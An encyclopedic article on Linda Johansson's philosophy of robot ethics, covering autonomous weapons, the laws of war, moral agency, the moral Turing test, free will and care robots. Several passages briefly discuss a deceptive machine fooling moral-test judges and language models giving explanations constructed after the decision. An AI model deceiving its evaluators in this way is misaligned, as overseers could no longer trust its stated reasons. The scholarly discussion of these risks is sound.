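# Linda Johansson on moral agency and the ethics of autonomous military robots

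## Linda Johansson's career and the questions the work addresses

Linda Johansson is a philosopher who worked on robot ethics at KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm and earned a doctorate there in 2013. In much of this work, Johansson examines whether a country may fight with drones, what would follow if robots replaced soldiers, and whether the laws of war are adequate for either. The rest is about whether a robot could ever do wrong in the way a person does and deserve blame for it, and which moral theory designers should give a robot that has to make moral choices, for example in a hospital.

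Johansson wrote a first thesis, *Robots and Moral Agency* (2011), for a licentiate. This is a Swedish research degree between a master's and a doctorate. It takes about two years of full-time study, half the length of a doctorate, and many doctoral students take it on the way. In KTH's *Dissertations*, the university's list of philosophy theses, Johansson's licentiate is number 37 and the doctorate number 43. (One catalogue entry places the licentiate at Stockholm University, which is a mistake.)

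*Future of robot warfare poses ethical questions*, a KTH interview about the doctoral thesis, introduces Johansson as a researcher in robot ethics at the university. Electronics Online reprinted the interview as *Ethics of drone warfare* on 29 May 2014. Johansson later wrote the foreword to *Robotik* (Fri Tanke, 2020), the Swedish edition of engineer Alan Winfield's introduction to robotics, and signed it as a doctor of philosophy without naming an employer.

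### The seven papers of the thesis

Johansson's doctoral thesis, *Autonomous Systems in Society and War* (2013), is a collection of seven papers. She sorts the five philosophical ones into three groups. Papers I and II are about the ethics of using autonomous systems, especially military robots. Paper III is about making sure that advanced robots behave ethically. Papers IV and V are about agency and responsibility. The last two papers deal with methods for assessing technologies that might disrupt a society.

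- Paper I (use): in *Is it morally right to use unmanned aerial vehicles (uavs) in war?* (2011), Johansson, as sole author, argues that drones may settle which moral theory people read into the laws of war.
- Paper II (use): Johansson asks whether replacing soldiers with more advanced, autonomous robots undermines the justification for killing in war, and answers that it substantially does if the replacement goes far enough.
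- Paper III (ethical behaviour): in *Robots and the Ethics of Care* (2013), again alone, Johansson considers whether a care robot should run on the ethics of care, a moral theory that starts from relationships and the needs of dependent people.
- Paper IV (agency): in *The Functional Morality of Robots* (2010), also without co-authors, Johansson proposes a moral Turing test, in which people would judge a machine's moral behaviour and stated reasons as they would judge a person's.
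- Paper V (agency): Johansson asks whether robots can have free will in the sense that matters when a court holds a human being responsible.
- Paper VI (method): Carlsen, Dreborg and colleagues (2010), in *Assessing socially disruptive technological change*, propose four principles for giving advice on such technologies. Johansson is one of six authors, with Henrik Carlsen, Karl Henrik Dreborg, Marion Godman, Sven Ove Hansson and Per Wikman-Svahn.
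- Paper VII (method): Johansson takes the approach of paper VI to autonomous systems. To judge by its subject, the published version is the article by Carlsen, Johansson and colleagues (2014), *Co-evolutionary scenarios for creative prototyping of future robot systems for civil protection*, written with Wikman-Svahn and Dreborg.

The papers are not numbered in the order they were written. The one on the moral Turing test came out in 2010, and the one on drones in 2011. The two essays in the licentiate thesis have the same titles, and Johansson presented them there as examples of two kinds of machine ethics, the branch of applied ethics that deals with intelligent machines. The older kind is about what people decide to do with robots, and the newer kind is about the morality of the machines themselves. The doctoral thesis pairs each essay with another paper. Paper II extends the discussion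 of today's drones to the robots that might follow them, and paper V extends the discussion of consciousness to free will.

### Remote control and autonomy

The drones in Johansson's early papers are unmanned aerial vehicles (UAVs). In the foreword to Winfield's book, Johansson calls them remote-controlled machines whose autonomy consists mostly of navigation. A drone may find its own way to a place, but a human makes the final decision to kill. An autonomous weapon, by contrast, selects and attacks targets without a person deciding on each attack. *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Blog of the APA, 2022) similarly defines such weapons as AI systems that make and act on decisions about killing enemy soldiers without direct human intervention.

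The word "autonomy" causes confusion because engineers and philosophers use it differently. Behdadi and Munthe (2020) point out in *A Normative Approach to Artificial Moral Agency* that for a weapon or a vehicle it usually means only independence from direct human control, a weak condition by philosophical standards. In moral philosophy, an autonomous being governs itself by reasons or principles that are in some sense its own. Johansson treats autonomy as a matter of degree. She observes in the foreword that people call a vacuum cleaner autonomous, while philosophers require much more, and some of them doubt that even human beings are autonomous enough to answer for their actions. Winfield adds an energy requirement that philosophers seldom mention, since a robot that depends on people to charge it is not fully independent of them. The book describes robots that feed themselves, including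 one that catches slugs.

There is also a grey area between the remotely flown drone and the autonomous weapon. Governments and armed forces often promise that a human will always remain in the "decision loop", meaning that a person must approve each attack. Johansson is sceptical. According to the foreword, people in several known cases have stepped out of the loop of their own accord and trusted the machine too much, especially when decisions had to be quick. If that is right, a weapon's autonomy does not depend only on its design. If an operator has two seconds to accept or reject each target that a computer proposes, and accepts them all, the computer is in practice choosing the targets, even though a human formally approves each attack.

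Governments were taking up the subject as Johansson finished this work. In May 2014, representatives of 87 countries met in Geneva for the first multilateral conference on lethal autonomous systems. As Johansson describes the meeting, one side wanted a preventive ban on developing, producing or using such weapons. Human Rights Watch, which coordinates the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, held this position and cited military experts who thought the weapons could exist within 20 to 30 years. The other side preferred to wait and see, partly because robots might reduce deaths among soldiers.

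### The rules of war

Philosophers and lawyers usually divide the laws of war into rules on when a state may start a war and rules on how anyone may fight once it has begun. Three rules matter for Johansson's arguments.

Under the principle of last resort, a state may start a war only after it has tried the reasonable peaceful alternatives, or when they clearly have no chance of working. The principle comes more from just war theory, the philosophical tradition behind much of the modern law of war, than from any treaty. In the 2011 paper, Johansson worries that drones lower the threshold for war, because a government that can attack without risking its own soldiers has less reason to keep negotiating.

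The principle of distinction, which governs conduct during war, requires fighters to tell military targets from civilian ones and attack only the military ones. The Swedish development association FUF gives an argument for and against autonomous weapons on this point: robots in many cases make fewer mistakes than people, but a programming error could leave a robot unable to recognise a civilian.

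Proportionality applies when an attack on a military target will foreseeably harm civilians too. That harm must not be excessive compared with the military advantage the attacker expects. FUF describes the rule as a balance between civilian damage and military damage, and raises the question of how anyone could weigh lost machines against human lives. This is less of a puzzle under the more usual wording, because an attacker who destroys a robot may count whatever military advantage that brings, just as with a tank. A harder question arises when the attacker's own force consists of robots. Commanders sometimes defend an attack that kills civilians by saying that any gentler method would have killed their own soldiers. A commander of robots cannot use that defence, because there are no soldiers to protect.

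"Reasonable" alternatives and "excessive" harm have no fixed measure, so someone who adds up total welfare will interpret them differently from someone who thinks civilians have rights that no gain can override. Johansson argues in paper I that this makes the laws too broad.

### Two views of moral agency

A moral agent is a being whose actions can be right or wrong and who can appropriately be praised or blamed for them. An adult human is a clear example, while a storm is not a moral agent even if it kills people. A moral agent is morally responsible for a particular action if praise or blame for that action is appropriate. Someone who hands over a key at gunpoint is still a moral agent, but may not be responsible for the burglary that follows.

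Philosophers who write about machines mostly hold one of two views of what agency takes, and Søvik (2022), in *How a non-conscious robot could be an agent*, calls their supporters standardists and functionalists. On the standard view, a moral agent needs certain inner states: rationality, free will or autonomy, and consciousness in the sense that there is something it is like to be that agent. Deborah Johnson, a leading defender of this view, set out four conditions in 2006, which Behdadi and Munthe summarise:

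1. The entity causes a physical event with its body.
2. It has an internal state, made up of desires, beliefs and similar states of its own, that amounts to a reason to act in a certain way.
3. That internal state is the direct cause of the event.
4. The event has some morally important effect.

Suppose an automatic sentry gun shoots a farmer. Although the gun moves and the farmer's death matters, on Johnson's account the gun did not act in the moral sense, because it has no desires or beliefs and so no reason of its own caused the shot. Johnson also argues that however independently computers come to behave, they will remain products of human behaviour, institutions and decisions, and any purposes they have come from their designers.

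On the functionalist view, moral agency requires only the right behaviour and responses, whatever lies behind them. Luciano Floridi and Jeff Sanders defended a "mind-less morality" of this kind in 2004. They start from the point that any list of conditions depends on how much detail one keeps when generalising from human beings, which they call the level of abstraction. Stay close to the adult human and consciousness will be on the list. Step further back and a shorter list remains:

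1. Interactivity: the entity interacts with its surroundings.
2. Independence: it can change itself and its interactions without immediate influence from outside. (Floridi and Sanders call this autonomy. Behdadi and Munthe renamed it to avoid the confusion over that word.)
3. Adaptability: it can alter how it makes those changes in light of what came of its earlier interactions.

A sentry gun with a fixed program fails the condition of adaptability. A gun that revises its own rule for firing after each encounter could meet all three conditions, but so could a good spam filter. Because none of the conditions is about morality, Floridi and Sanders also require that the entity's actions can cause moral good or evil.

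The disagreement is largely about consciousness. Defenders of the standard view argue that nobody can judge a moral situation competently without compassion, moral emotion and a conscious grasp of what is at stake, and that blame is pointless when its target cannot feel shame or remorse. Floridi and Sanders reply that nobody has direct access to another's mind. People decide whether someone else is a moral agent from what they can observe, so requiring consciousness adds nothing anyone could check. This is a good point about how people recognise agents, but the standard view is about what agents are. Observable behaviour could be a sign of moral agency, as a rash is a sign of measles, without being what makes something a moral agent.

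As Behdadi and Munthe read the 2010 paper, Johansson accepts that moral agency requires desires and beliefs, and perhaps consciousness, but holds that anything showing the usual outward signs of these states should count as having them. This makes the position hard to label. Behdadi and Munthe list Johansson among those who think consciousness essential, while Johansson's own summary in the thesis calls the approach functionalistic. Both descriptions are partly right, because Johansson defines moral agency by inner states but uses behaviour to judge whether they are present. Johnson's argument from design is a separate challenge, because a robot could show every outward sign of a mind and still be following norms that somebody else chose. Johansson addresses that problem in Paper V, arguing that autonomy with respect to norms is crucial.

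### The responsibility gap

Whether a robot can be a moral agent matters in practice partly because of the responsibility gap, a case in which a machine does harm and no human fairly deserves the blame. The philosopher Andreas Matthias named the problem in a 2004 paper on machines that learn. Ordinarily the maker or the operator is responsible for what a machine does, because one of them controls it and can foresee its behaviour. A machine that rewrites its own rules from experience is harder to control and predict. If people deserve blame only for what they could control, then perhaps neither the maker nor the operator deserves any.

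Robert Sparrow applied the problem to war in the 2007 article "Killer robots". Suppose an autonomous weapon deliberately bombs soldiers who have already surrendered. The programmers could not predict the decision, and may have warned the army that such things could happen. The commanding officer sent the weapon out but did not order this attack. The weapon cannot suffer, so Sparrow sees no sense in punishing it. Since fighting justly requires that somebody answer for wrongful deaths, Sparrow concludes that using such weapons is unethical. The step about the officer is the most doubtful, because someone who knowingly sends out an unpredictable weapon puts other people's lives at risk, and people are already blamed for recklessness. A remotely flown drone does not raise the problem in this form, because an operator or a superior decides on the strike.

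Some of these gaps might close if machines could be moral agents, as Fabio Tollon also notes. Under Johansson's 2010 proposal, a robot that passed the moral Turing test would be responsible for its own actions. The proposal would not help with a weapon that learns enough to surprise its makers but would fail any test of moral understanding, and armies are likely to have that kind of weapon first.

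## The 2010 proposal to test robots as moral agents

In *The Functional Morality of Robots*, a nine-page article from 2010, Johansson argues against the common view that a robot cannot be morally responsible for what it does. The argument has five steps:

1. To decide whether a human being is a moral agent, people look at how that person behaves and listen to the reasons the person gives. In this way they find out whether the person understood the situation properly.
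2. Nobody can determine who really understands a moral situation and who only handles the words correctly.
3. Robots therefore deserve the same criteria as humans.
4. A moral Turing test applies those criteria to a robot.
5. So if a robot passes the test, people should hold it morally responsible for its actions.

The argument depends mostly on step 2. Johansson doubts that anyone can tell semantic understanding, a grasp of what words mean, from merely syntactic understanding, a command of the rules for combining them. John Searle draws this contrast in his 1980 essay "Minds, brains, and programs", which *Autonomous Systems in Society and War* lists among its references. Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines sitting in a closed room with boxes of Chinese characters and a rulebook in English. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. He looks up the shapes and passes back the characters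 the rulebook prescribes. The answers are so good that the people outside think they are dealing with a native speaker. He concludes that a computer cannot understand anything merely by running a program, because a program is a rulebook of this kind.

Johansson's premise is that people outside Searle's Chinese room cannot tell whether anyone inside understands Chinese, and that everyone is in much the same position towards everyone else. Searle knew this reply, and answered that the question is what we attribute to other people when we say they understand, not how we know that they do. His answer is fair if the question is what understanding consists in, but Johansson is asking how to treat a robot when nobody can check whether it understands.

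### The uploaded mind and the robot aliens

A colleague and a robot still differ in an obvious way. A person knows from experience what it is like to understand something, and can reasonably assume that other people understand things too, because they have similar brains and had similar childhoods. This reasoning does not extend to a machine, which has neither a similar brain nor a similar childhood. Johansson supports the argument with two thought experiments, which both seem intended to address this difference.

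In the first, someone transfers a human mind into a computer. Suppose this happens to a surgeon. The next day she remembers her patients, gives the same reasons for the same decisions and admits to a mistake she made last week. It would be strange to stop holding her responsible because her mind now runs on a computer. If she is still responsible, moral agency does not require a brain.

In the second case, aliens turn out to be robots. Suppose they have lived among people for years, kept and broken promises, and apologised for the broken ones. Then one has an accident, and the doctors find circuits. Few of its neighbours would conclude that it had never wronged anyone. One might explain the surgeon's responsibility as left over from an earlier human life, but that explanation isn't available for the aliens, who have no human past.

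Both cases are persuasive about what a moral agent can be made of, but less so about whether good behaviour is enough. Someone who thinks that agency requires consciousness can say that the surgeon is responsible only if her consciousness survived the transfer. If the doctors found a radio receiver inside the alien, through which someone on another planet chose its every word, the neighbours would blame that person. They would also reconsider whether the alien was a moral agent if the doctors found an enormous table of ready-made replies, roughly the case that the philosopher Ned Block put forward in 1981 against behavioural tests of intelligence. A robot's inner workings can therefore count against it even after years of flawless conduct, so step 3 is less secure than it looks.

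### How the test would work

The test is older than Johansson's article. In 1950 Alan Turing described a game in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Colin Allen, Gary Varner and Jason Zinser considered a moral version in 2000, as Beavers (2011) recounts in *Moral Machines and the Threat of Ethical Nihilism*. In that version the conversation is about morality, and the machine passes if the judges cannot tell it from the human. Allen, Varner and Zinser saw that a machine might fail because its answers were so good that the judges could identify it. They therefore also proposed a comparative test, in which the judges decide which of two sets of responses is more moral.

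Johansson's argument requires only that the judges assess a robot's conduct and reasons as they would a person's. A robot could do well at that even if the judges knew it was a robot, so her argument does not seem to need the guessing game.

Suppose a commander at a checkpoint orders an armed robot to fire on an approaching van, and the robot refuses. The refusal alone doesn't show that the robot is a moral agent, since a jammed trigger would have had the same result. So an investigator questions the robot, as a military court would question a soldier. The robot answers that there was a child in the passenger seat and that the van was slowing down. This is a good reason, but a very simple program could produce it, such as one with a rule against firing whenever the camera detects a small face. The investigator therefore asks whether the robot would have fired if the child had been a doll,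 or if the van had been speeding up and the guards behind the barrier had no time to run. The investigator also asks whether the commander did wrong or just hadn't seen the child.

A robot that has only the rule about faces will soon give a bad answer. If a robot handles all the questions, and at the next checkpoint acts as its answers would lead one to expect, it has done about as much as people ask of a soldier. Under Johansson's proposal it is a moral agent, and if the guards had died because of its refusal, it could be to blame. But if someone had tampered with the camera, the robot might be a moral agent without being responsible for the deaths, like a soldier misled by forged orders.

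### Treating robots "as if" they were agents

A pass could mean that the robot really understands, or only that people ought to treat it as though it did. Behdadi and Munthe take Johansson to mean the latter, and call this an "as if" approach to inner states. They compare it with Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, the strategy of explaining a thing's behaviour by crediting it with beliefs and desires. They see three possible views of consciousness behind the proposal:

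- Consciousness is something distinct from its outward signs, but in practice people need to attend only to the signs.
- Consciousness is the same thing as the signs by which people recognise it.
- Johansson leaves open what consciousness is, and makes only the practical point.

Behdadi and Munthe find the last of these the most charitable, since it commits Johansson to the least controversial philosophy. In the abstract of *Autonomous Systems in Society and War*, Johansson writes that robots "should be considered agents if they can behave as if they are", which is about how to treat robots, although the word "functionalistic" in the same sentence might suggest that consciousness simply is its outward signs. The 2010 argument also supports this reading. If understanding were nothing more than its outward signs, anyone could find out who understands by observing those signs, and step 2 would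 be false.

The choice between these views would matter if scientists built a reliable detector for consciousness and it found nothing in a robot that had passed the moral test. If agency requires consciousness, and consciousness is distinct from its signs, people would have to stop treating the robot as an agent. If consciousness is just its signs, the detector would be measuring something other than consciousness.

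Behdadi and Munthe also use Johansson's position against Floridi and Sanders's "mind-less morality". If people can keep consciousness in the definition of a moral agent and still judge by behaviour, as they always have, there is no need to drop it.

### Imitation and the right reasons

In *Against the moral Turing test*, Arnold and Scheutz (2016) object that the test relies on imitation. A machine that only has to resemble a moral person may deceive its judges or reason badly while appearing moral. It may also behave worse than it could, because human conduct is not a very high standard. They prefer verification, which means that engineers should design a system to represent explicitly the norms behind its decisions, so that others can check how it reaches them. At the checkpoint, an inspector would check which norms led the robot to refuse, instead of interviewing it.

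This is the better method for deciding whether to deploy the robot. It does not show whether the robot deserves blame, since engineers can also verify the control system of a lift, and nobody blames a lift. But the objection does weaken step 3. People judge each other by words and conduct because they have little other evidence. They may have more evidence about a robot, since engineers can examine its internal workings, and it would be odd to ignore that evidence for the sake of equal treatment. Johansson's best reply is probably that the same criteria should include all the available evidence, for humans as well as robots, which would make the test only one part of the inquiry.

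Thomas and Hussain (2023), in *Moral Attribution in Moral Turing Test*, object that the test measures how well a machine talks about morality, when morality is mainly about what one does. This has less force against Johansson, who counts behaviour as well as reasons, but observing behaviour would make her test long, since the investigator would have to follow the robot from one checkpoint to the next. Parthemore and Whitby (2013), in *When is any agent a moral agent*, reject any litmus test and would rather map the nature and extent of an agent's moral agency. They are right that extent matters, because a single pass mark would not show that an agent, like a ten-year-old, can be responsible for some things and not for others.

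Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser would not accept good conduct as proof of moral agency. In a 2015 paper that Behdadi and Munthe quote, they argue that even a robot whose moral decisions matched or surpassed human ones could not make them for the right reasons. Suppose that two soldiers each spare a prisoner, one out of respect for the prisoner's life and the other because a camera is running. Only the first soldier acts for the right reason. Purves and colleagues think that a robot could never do so, because it could not have consciousness or practical wisdom. They add that it would lack the intuitions needed for wide reflective equilibrium, a method in which people adjust their principles and their judgements about cases until the two fit together.

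Behdadi and Munthe reply that the claim that no machine could have practical wisdom needs to be proved, not assumed. Wisdom, beliefs and desires may all be dispositions, or tendencies to respond in certain ways, and a machine could have those. They concede that consciousness is harder to dismiss in this way. But this returns to the question Johansson's argument started from, which is how anyone could know that a machine that behaves just like a conscious person is not conscious.

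The example of the two soldiers also supports Johansson's proposal. Switching off the camera can reveal the second soldier's reasons, because different reasons usually lead to different conduct in some situation, and a good investigator looks for that situation. The objection fully applies only to a robot that would act like the conscientious soldier in every possible case.

### Whether blaming a robot achieves anything

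Much of what people do when they hold someone responsible does not obviously depend on whether that person feels shame or remorse. They demand an explanation and criticise it, expect different conduct next time, and withdraw their trust if the conduct does not change. It would make sense to treat the checkpoint robot this way even if it could feel neither shame nor remorse, provided that it could learn from the criticism.

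*Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots*, published in The Gradient, defends punishing robots, against Sparrow. It starts from Sparrow's own assumption that future robots will learn from experience and act on beliefs, desires and values that they can revise. Behdadi and Munthe review milder proposals. Floridi and Sanders would censure or reprogram a harmful machine without blaming it. Mark Coeckelbergh has suggested that machines could have artificial versions of guilt, remorse and pride, which would help them learn.

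This will not satisfy someone who thinks that blame is a matter of what wrongdoers deserve, because correcting a machine is not the same as blaming it, just as a mechanic who adjusts faulty brakes is not blaming the car. Some authors hold that usefulness is enough to justify blame. Behdadi and Munthe ask whether, in that case, people should also start blaming infants whenever that had social value. Johansson may have become more careful on this point. According to KTH, her doctoral thesis suggests that it is time to begin examining whether advanced robots should answer for their actions, which is a weaker claim than her 2010 conclusion.

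If a robot can be blamed for its actions in war, a general could also use it as an excuse. Johansson's proposal does not require anyone to accept that excuse, because blaming the robot need not reduce the general's blame. An officer who knowingly sends out a reckless soldier is at fault along with the soldier, and the same could be true if the soldier were a robot.

Behdadi and Munthe add a precautionary argument for the "as if" policy. They say that people are bound to make some mistakes about who is a moral agent, and that it is better to include beings that are not agents than to exclude beings that are. Precaution is a good reason not to mistreat something that may have a mind, but a weaker reason to blame it. If people wrongly count a robot as a moral agent, they may overlook the humans who deployed it or trust its judgement too much, and either mistake could get someone killed.

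More recently, Bohn (2024) argued in *The Moral Turing Test* that the test is a good sufficiency test for whether an artificial intelligence acts morally. Passing such a test is enough to show this, but failing it proves nothing. The test therefore does not wrongly rule out a machine whose answers are too good to seem human, or people whose disabilities prevent them from explaining themselves. Deception is still a problem, because a deceptive machine passes when it should fail. Being responsible requires more than acting morally, so Bohn's conclusion is more modest than Johansson's. Diane Proudfoot responded to the article the same year, and Bohn published a reply in 2025.

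### Language models take the test

Language models can now hold a sensible conversation about a moral problem, which no machine could do in 2010. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) tried the test on one such model, OpenAI's GPT-4. A representative sample of 299 US adults first rated moral evaluations by people and by GPT-4 without knowing their source. They rated GPT-4's evaluations higher on almost every dimension, including virtuousness, intelligence and trustworthiness, which amounts to a pass on the comparative test.

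The participants then judged whether a human or a computer had written each evaluation. They did significantly better than chance, so GPT-4 failed the original version. Aharoni and colleagues suspect that participants identified GPT-4 by the quality of its answers, though they allow for other explanations. If so, GPT-4 failed in the way that Allen, Varner and Zinser had foreseen.

Johansson's proposed test is more demanding than this experiment, in which participants judged finished texts without cross-examining the author, and GPT-4 had not done anything that it needed to justify. Other experiments suggest that the set-up makes a large difference. When 230 people judged responses to moral dilemmas, they preferred those of language models, but were less likely to agree with a response if they believed that a machine had written it. A judge who knows that the defendant is a robot may therefore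 be unfair to it. When researchers hid the morally relevant features of a case among irrelevant details, several models did significantly worse than people at identifying those features. Newer models may do better, but a robot at a checkpoint would constantly have to pick out the relevant facts for itself.

Brophy (2025), in *Black Box Deployed*, keeps the idea of judging machines by their behaviour but gives up the conclusion about responsibility. Brophy proposes ten criteria for language models that make decisions with moral consequences, such as one that drives a public bus:

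- moral concordance, or agreement with widely accepted moral principles
- sensitivity to context
- normative integrity, or steady loyalty to a set of values
- metaethical awareness, which includes respect for the fact that people hold different moral views
- resilience, for example when someone tries to manipulate the system
- trustworthiness
- corrigibility, or openness to correction
- partial transparency about how it reached a decision
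- functional autonomy, or the ability to work independently within ethical bounds
- moral imagination

Brophy assumes that language models are not moral agents, and thinks the blame for what they do probably lies with designers, companies or regulators. The criteria are only meant for deciding whether a system is fit for use.

Brophy also describes a difficulty for Johansson, which is that a language model often constructs its explanation after the decision, and the explanation may not match the process that led to it. Brophy accepts this because a bus company mainly needs decisions that it can defend in public. Johansson's test, however, uses the stated reasons as evidence of how the robot understood the situation, and reasons made up afterwards are poor evidence of that. People also invent reasons after the fact, as psychologists have known since the 1970s, and they remain responsible for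 their actions. But the investigator at the checkpoint would have to rely more on what the robot does in varied cases and less on how it explains them.

### Agency without consciousness

Much of this dispute would disappear if moral agents did not have to be conscious. Semler (2025) argues in *Moral Agency without Consciousness* that they do not. Semler sets a stricter standard than Floridi and Sanders, requiring a moral agent to be able to act for moral reasons and be responsible for its actions. This takes four capacities: action, moral concepts, responsiveness to moral reasons, and moral understanding. Semler argues that each can exist without felt experience.

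Action, for example, requires beliefs, desires and intentions. Someone can take a passport to Zurich because they believe Switzerland is a country, although believing this does not feel like anything. Someone can also want a marker to write on a whiteboard without any feeling of wanting. Having moral concepts requires the ability to use them in sophisticated ways, which plausibly includes telling moral norms from conventions. Semler does think that a moral agent needs access consciousness, meaning that the contents of its mental states are available for memory and reasoning. But access consciousness concerns how information flows, and a being could have it without feeling anything.

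The Switzerland example is convincing. The marker example is less convincing, because those who think agency requires consciousness have other desires in mind, such as wanting a stranger not to suffer. They doubt that anyone could care in that way without feeling something. Semler replies that wanting the marker comes from a desire to share one's knowledge, and that even this desire need not feel like anything. If the same is true of moral concern, Johansson no longer needs to treat robots "as if" they were conscious. A thorough test would look for the capacities that agency requires, although a robot might still fake them.

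Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, distinguish basic, autonomous and moral agency. They argue that the AI systems of the time lacked even genuine agency and autonomy, because these systems worked within the rigid boundaries of pre-programmed objectives and did not truly pursue goals in their environment. If so, a language model can write better moral evaluations than most people without being an agent of any kind. This objection depends on where a machine's goals come from, which Johansson discusses in the paper on free will.

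## The 2013 thesis on free will, care robots and disruptive technology

In "The Pragmatic Robotic Agent", paper V of the thesis and her second paper on agency, Johansson asks whether robots can have free will in the sense people have in mind when they hold a human responsible in court. According to the abstract of *Autonomous Systems in Society and War*, her answer depends on autonomy with respect to norms, meaning how independent a robot is in the norms it acts on.

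### Free will in the courtroom

Determinism is the view that the past and the laws of nature together fix everything that happens, including every human choice. Philosophers have argued for centuries about whether anyone could be free if this were true, but courts decide cases without settling the question. In a burglary trial, the judge considers whether the defendant was sane, whether he knew the house was not his and whether someone forced him to break in, but does not acquit him just because the burglary had causes in his brain.

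Johansson asks only about free will in the sense that courts use, so she can leave determinism aside. If determinism is true, it applies to humans and robots alike, and courts still punish people who commit crimes. So a robot would not be excused just because earlier events had fixed what it did. If determinism is false, an engineer could make a robot less predictable by wiring it to a Geiger counter, but nobody would think that made it more responsible. According to Behdadi and Munthe, most people who write about machines as moral agents similarly assume that humans have free will, and ask whether a machine could originate and control its actions as humans do.

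A robot guarding a fuel depot can illustrate what autonomy with respect to norms might add. It plans its own patrols and learns to tell foxes from intruders, so engineers would call it autonomous. It also has a rule to fire on anyone who climbs the fence. The robot has some independence in its norms if it can notice that following the rule would mean shooting a child fetching a ball, and give up the rule for that reason, but none if it can only get better at applying the rule.

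People sometimes change their norms much more thoroughly than this. In *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility* (2016), Hakli and Mäkelä describe a boy who adopts the values of his tyrannical father, a soldier, and becomes a mercenary. After some years of killing, he begins to doubt what he is doing, gives up nearly all his old commitments and becomes a peace activist. They ask whether anyone could imagine this story about a robot. But courts do not require defendants to have changed this much. Most people keep most of the norms they grew up with, and courts hold them responsible because they could have reconsidered them. By that standard, a robot would probably need to be able to reconsider its norms, but not to have invented them.

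### Johnson's objection

Deborah Johnson thinks no computer could be free in the way morality requires. In *Computer systems* (2006), she argued that an agent needs more than the right beliefs and desires. It must also form an intention to act, which comes from its freedom. In her example, John and Jack have the same beliefs and desires. Both think a woman called Mary is about to do something reprehensible, want to stop her, and see a gun within reach. Only John shoots, and the difference is that he chose to. Johnson admits that this freedom is somewhat mysterious. She allows that some computers may be non-deterministic, but says nobody can know whether their freedom is like the human kind.

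This part of the objection does little to weaken Johansson's argument, because nobody can check whether John chose freely either. A court would convict him without finding out whether anything had determined his choice.

Johnson's argument about where a machine's actions come from is harder to answer. A child steps on a landmine years after a war and dies. No one else is nearby, and neither the mine's designer nor the soldiers who laid it meant to kill that child. Yet Johnson thinks it would be a mistake to say the mine acted by itself, since their intentions explain why it was there and why it exploded. She takes the same view of a program that searches the internet for vulnerable computers, plants a worm in them and learns from each attempt how to get into the next. Its designer may eventually not know exactly how it works, but "Even when it learns, it learns as it was programmed to learn",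 and the designer and the user have simply taken a risk with something they do not fully understand.

Johnson is right about both examples. The program improves its methods, but its purpose stays as the designer set it, and it cannot evaluate whether it should break into computers. A robot with autonomy in its norms could evaluate this, and might stop. So the examples do not show that such a robot would still be acting for its designer. Johnson could reply that the robot had only revised its norms in the way its designer programmed it to.

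### Genes, upbringing and brainwashing

The usual reply is that human beings did not design themselves either, so if outside shaping were enough to disqualify a robot, it would disqualify everyone. Behdadi and Munthe quote Thomas Powers, who compares a child's DNA to software and hardware supplied by its parents, and its upbringing to instructions from outside. They list Johansson's 2010 article among the works that give this reply, so she seems to have held this view before the thesis. Floridi and Sanders add that much software has no single designer. Teams write it, often from ready-made components of uncertain origin, and sometimes other programs produce it.

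This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that all outside influence rules out agency, but it leaves open whether some kinds of influence do. Hakli and Mäkelä argue that some kinds do. Most critics name a capacity that robots lack, and roboticists then promise to build it into the next generation. Hakli and Mäkelä instead grant robots every such capacity, including consciousness, emotions and the ability to reflect critically on their values. They still doubt that such a robot would be responsible, because of how it acquired these capacities.

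The main example comes from the philosopher Alfred Mele. Ann is a philosopher who works twelve hours a day, seven days a week, and loves it. Her colleague Beth is just as talented, but after years of reflection she has decided that other things matter more. Their dean wants Beth to work more, so he hires psychologists to find out what drives Ann and brainwashers to replace Beth's values with Ann's. Beth now works like Ann, enjoys it, and approves of her new life whenever she reflects on it. Mele thinks that Ann is autonomous and Beth is not, although their minds are alike in every relevant way.

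According to Hakli and Mäkelä, robots are in Beth's position. On Mele's account, an agent does not authentically hold a value if it cannot get rid of that value and did not cause this inability itself. Learning from experience would not help, because a robot needs an objective before it can learn anything, such as a reward function, a score it tries to maximize. Engineers choose that objective, and the robot cannot give it up.

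Mele holds that if a devil created a person with certain values fixed in place from the start, those values would be compelled too. This answers a possible objection, that the dean wronged Beth by destroying values she already had, while a new robot has no earlier values to destroy.

A better objection is that the argument seems to exclude people again. Hakli and Mäkelä say that the source of a compelled value does not have to be an agent. But evolution gave people a dread of pain and an attachment to their children, which they did not choose and few could give up. If those values do not undermine a parent's responsibility, Hakli and Mäkelä need some other difference between people and robots. The best candidate is probably how closely somebody controlled the values that resulted. Parents who want a religious child often fail to raise one, whereas a company can keep adjusting its robot until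 the robot puts the company first.

If control is what matters, the objection applies to some robots more than others. Many learning systems use a reward function only during training. Afterwards the robot acts on whatever aims it has picked up, which neither it nor anyone else chose and which may differ from those its engineers wanted.

Courts also pay less attention to a person's history than Mele does. In 1976 an American jury convicted the newspaper heiress Patricia Hearst of robbing a bank with the group that had kidnapped her in 1974, although her lawyers argued that the group had brainwashed her. President Carter commuted her sentence in 1979, which suggests that the verdict left some people uneasy. Still, if we judge robots as courts judge people, a robot's origin may matter less than Hakli and Mäkelä think, and its present ability to reconsider its norms may matter more. This would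 not excuse the robot's designers, just as Hearst's conviction did not excuse her kidnappers.

### The ethics of care in a hospital

Paper III, "Robots and the Ethics of Care", addresses a more immediate problem, how to make a robot behave well. Johansson describes two methods and mixtures of them. Engineers who work top-down program the robot with a moral theory, such as utilitarianism, which tells it to bring about as much well-being as possible, or with Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics. Engineers who work bottom-up let the robot learn, much as a child does. But a programmed robot will meet cases that its programmers never thought of, and a learning robot may pick up bad habits, for instance from busy nurses who avoid patients who complain.

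Most earlier authors had considered utilitarianism or a theory of duties, and had written about advanced robots in general. Johansson instead considers the ethics of care and robots in health care. Because the ethics of care has several versions, she first tries to establish what "care" should mean in it. She proposes separating natural care from ethical care. In everyday speech the word covers many things, including fondness and worry, but in a moral theory it has to be a value that can guide action.

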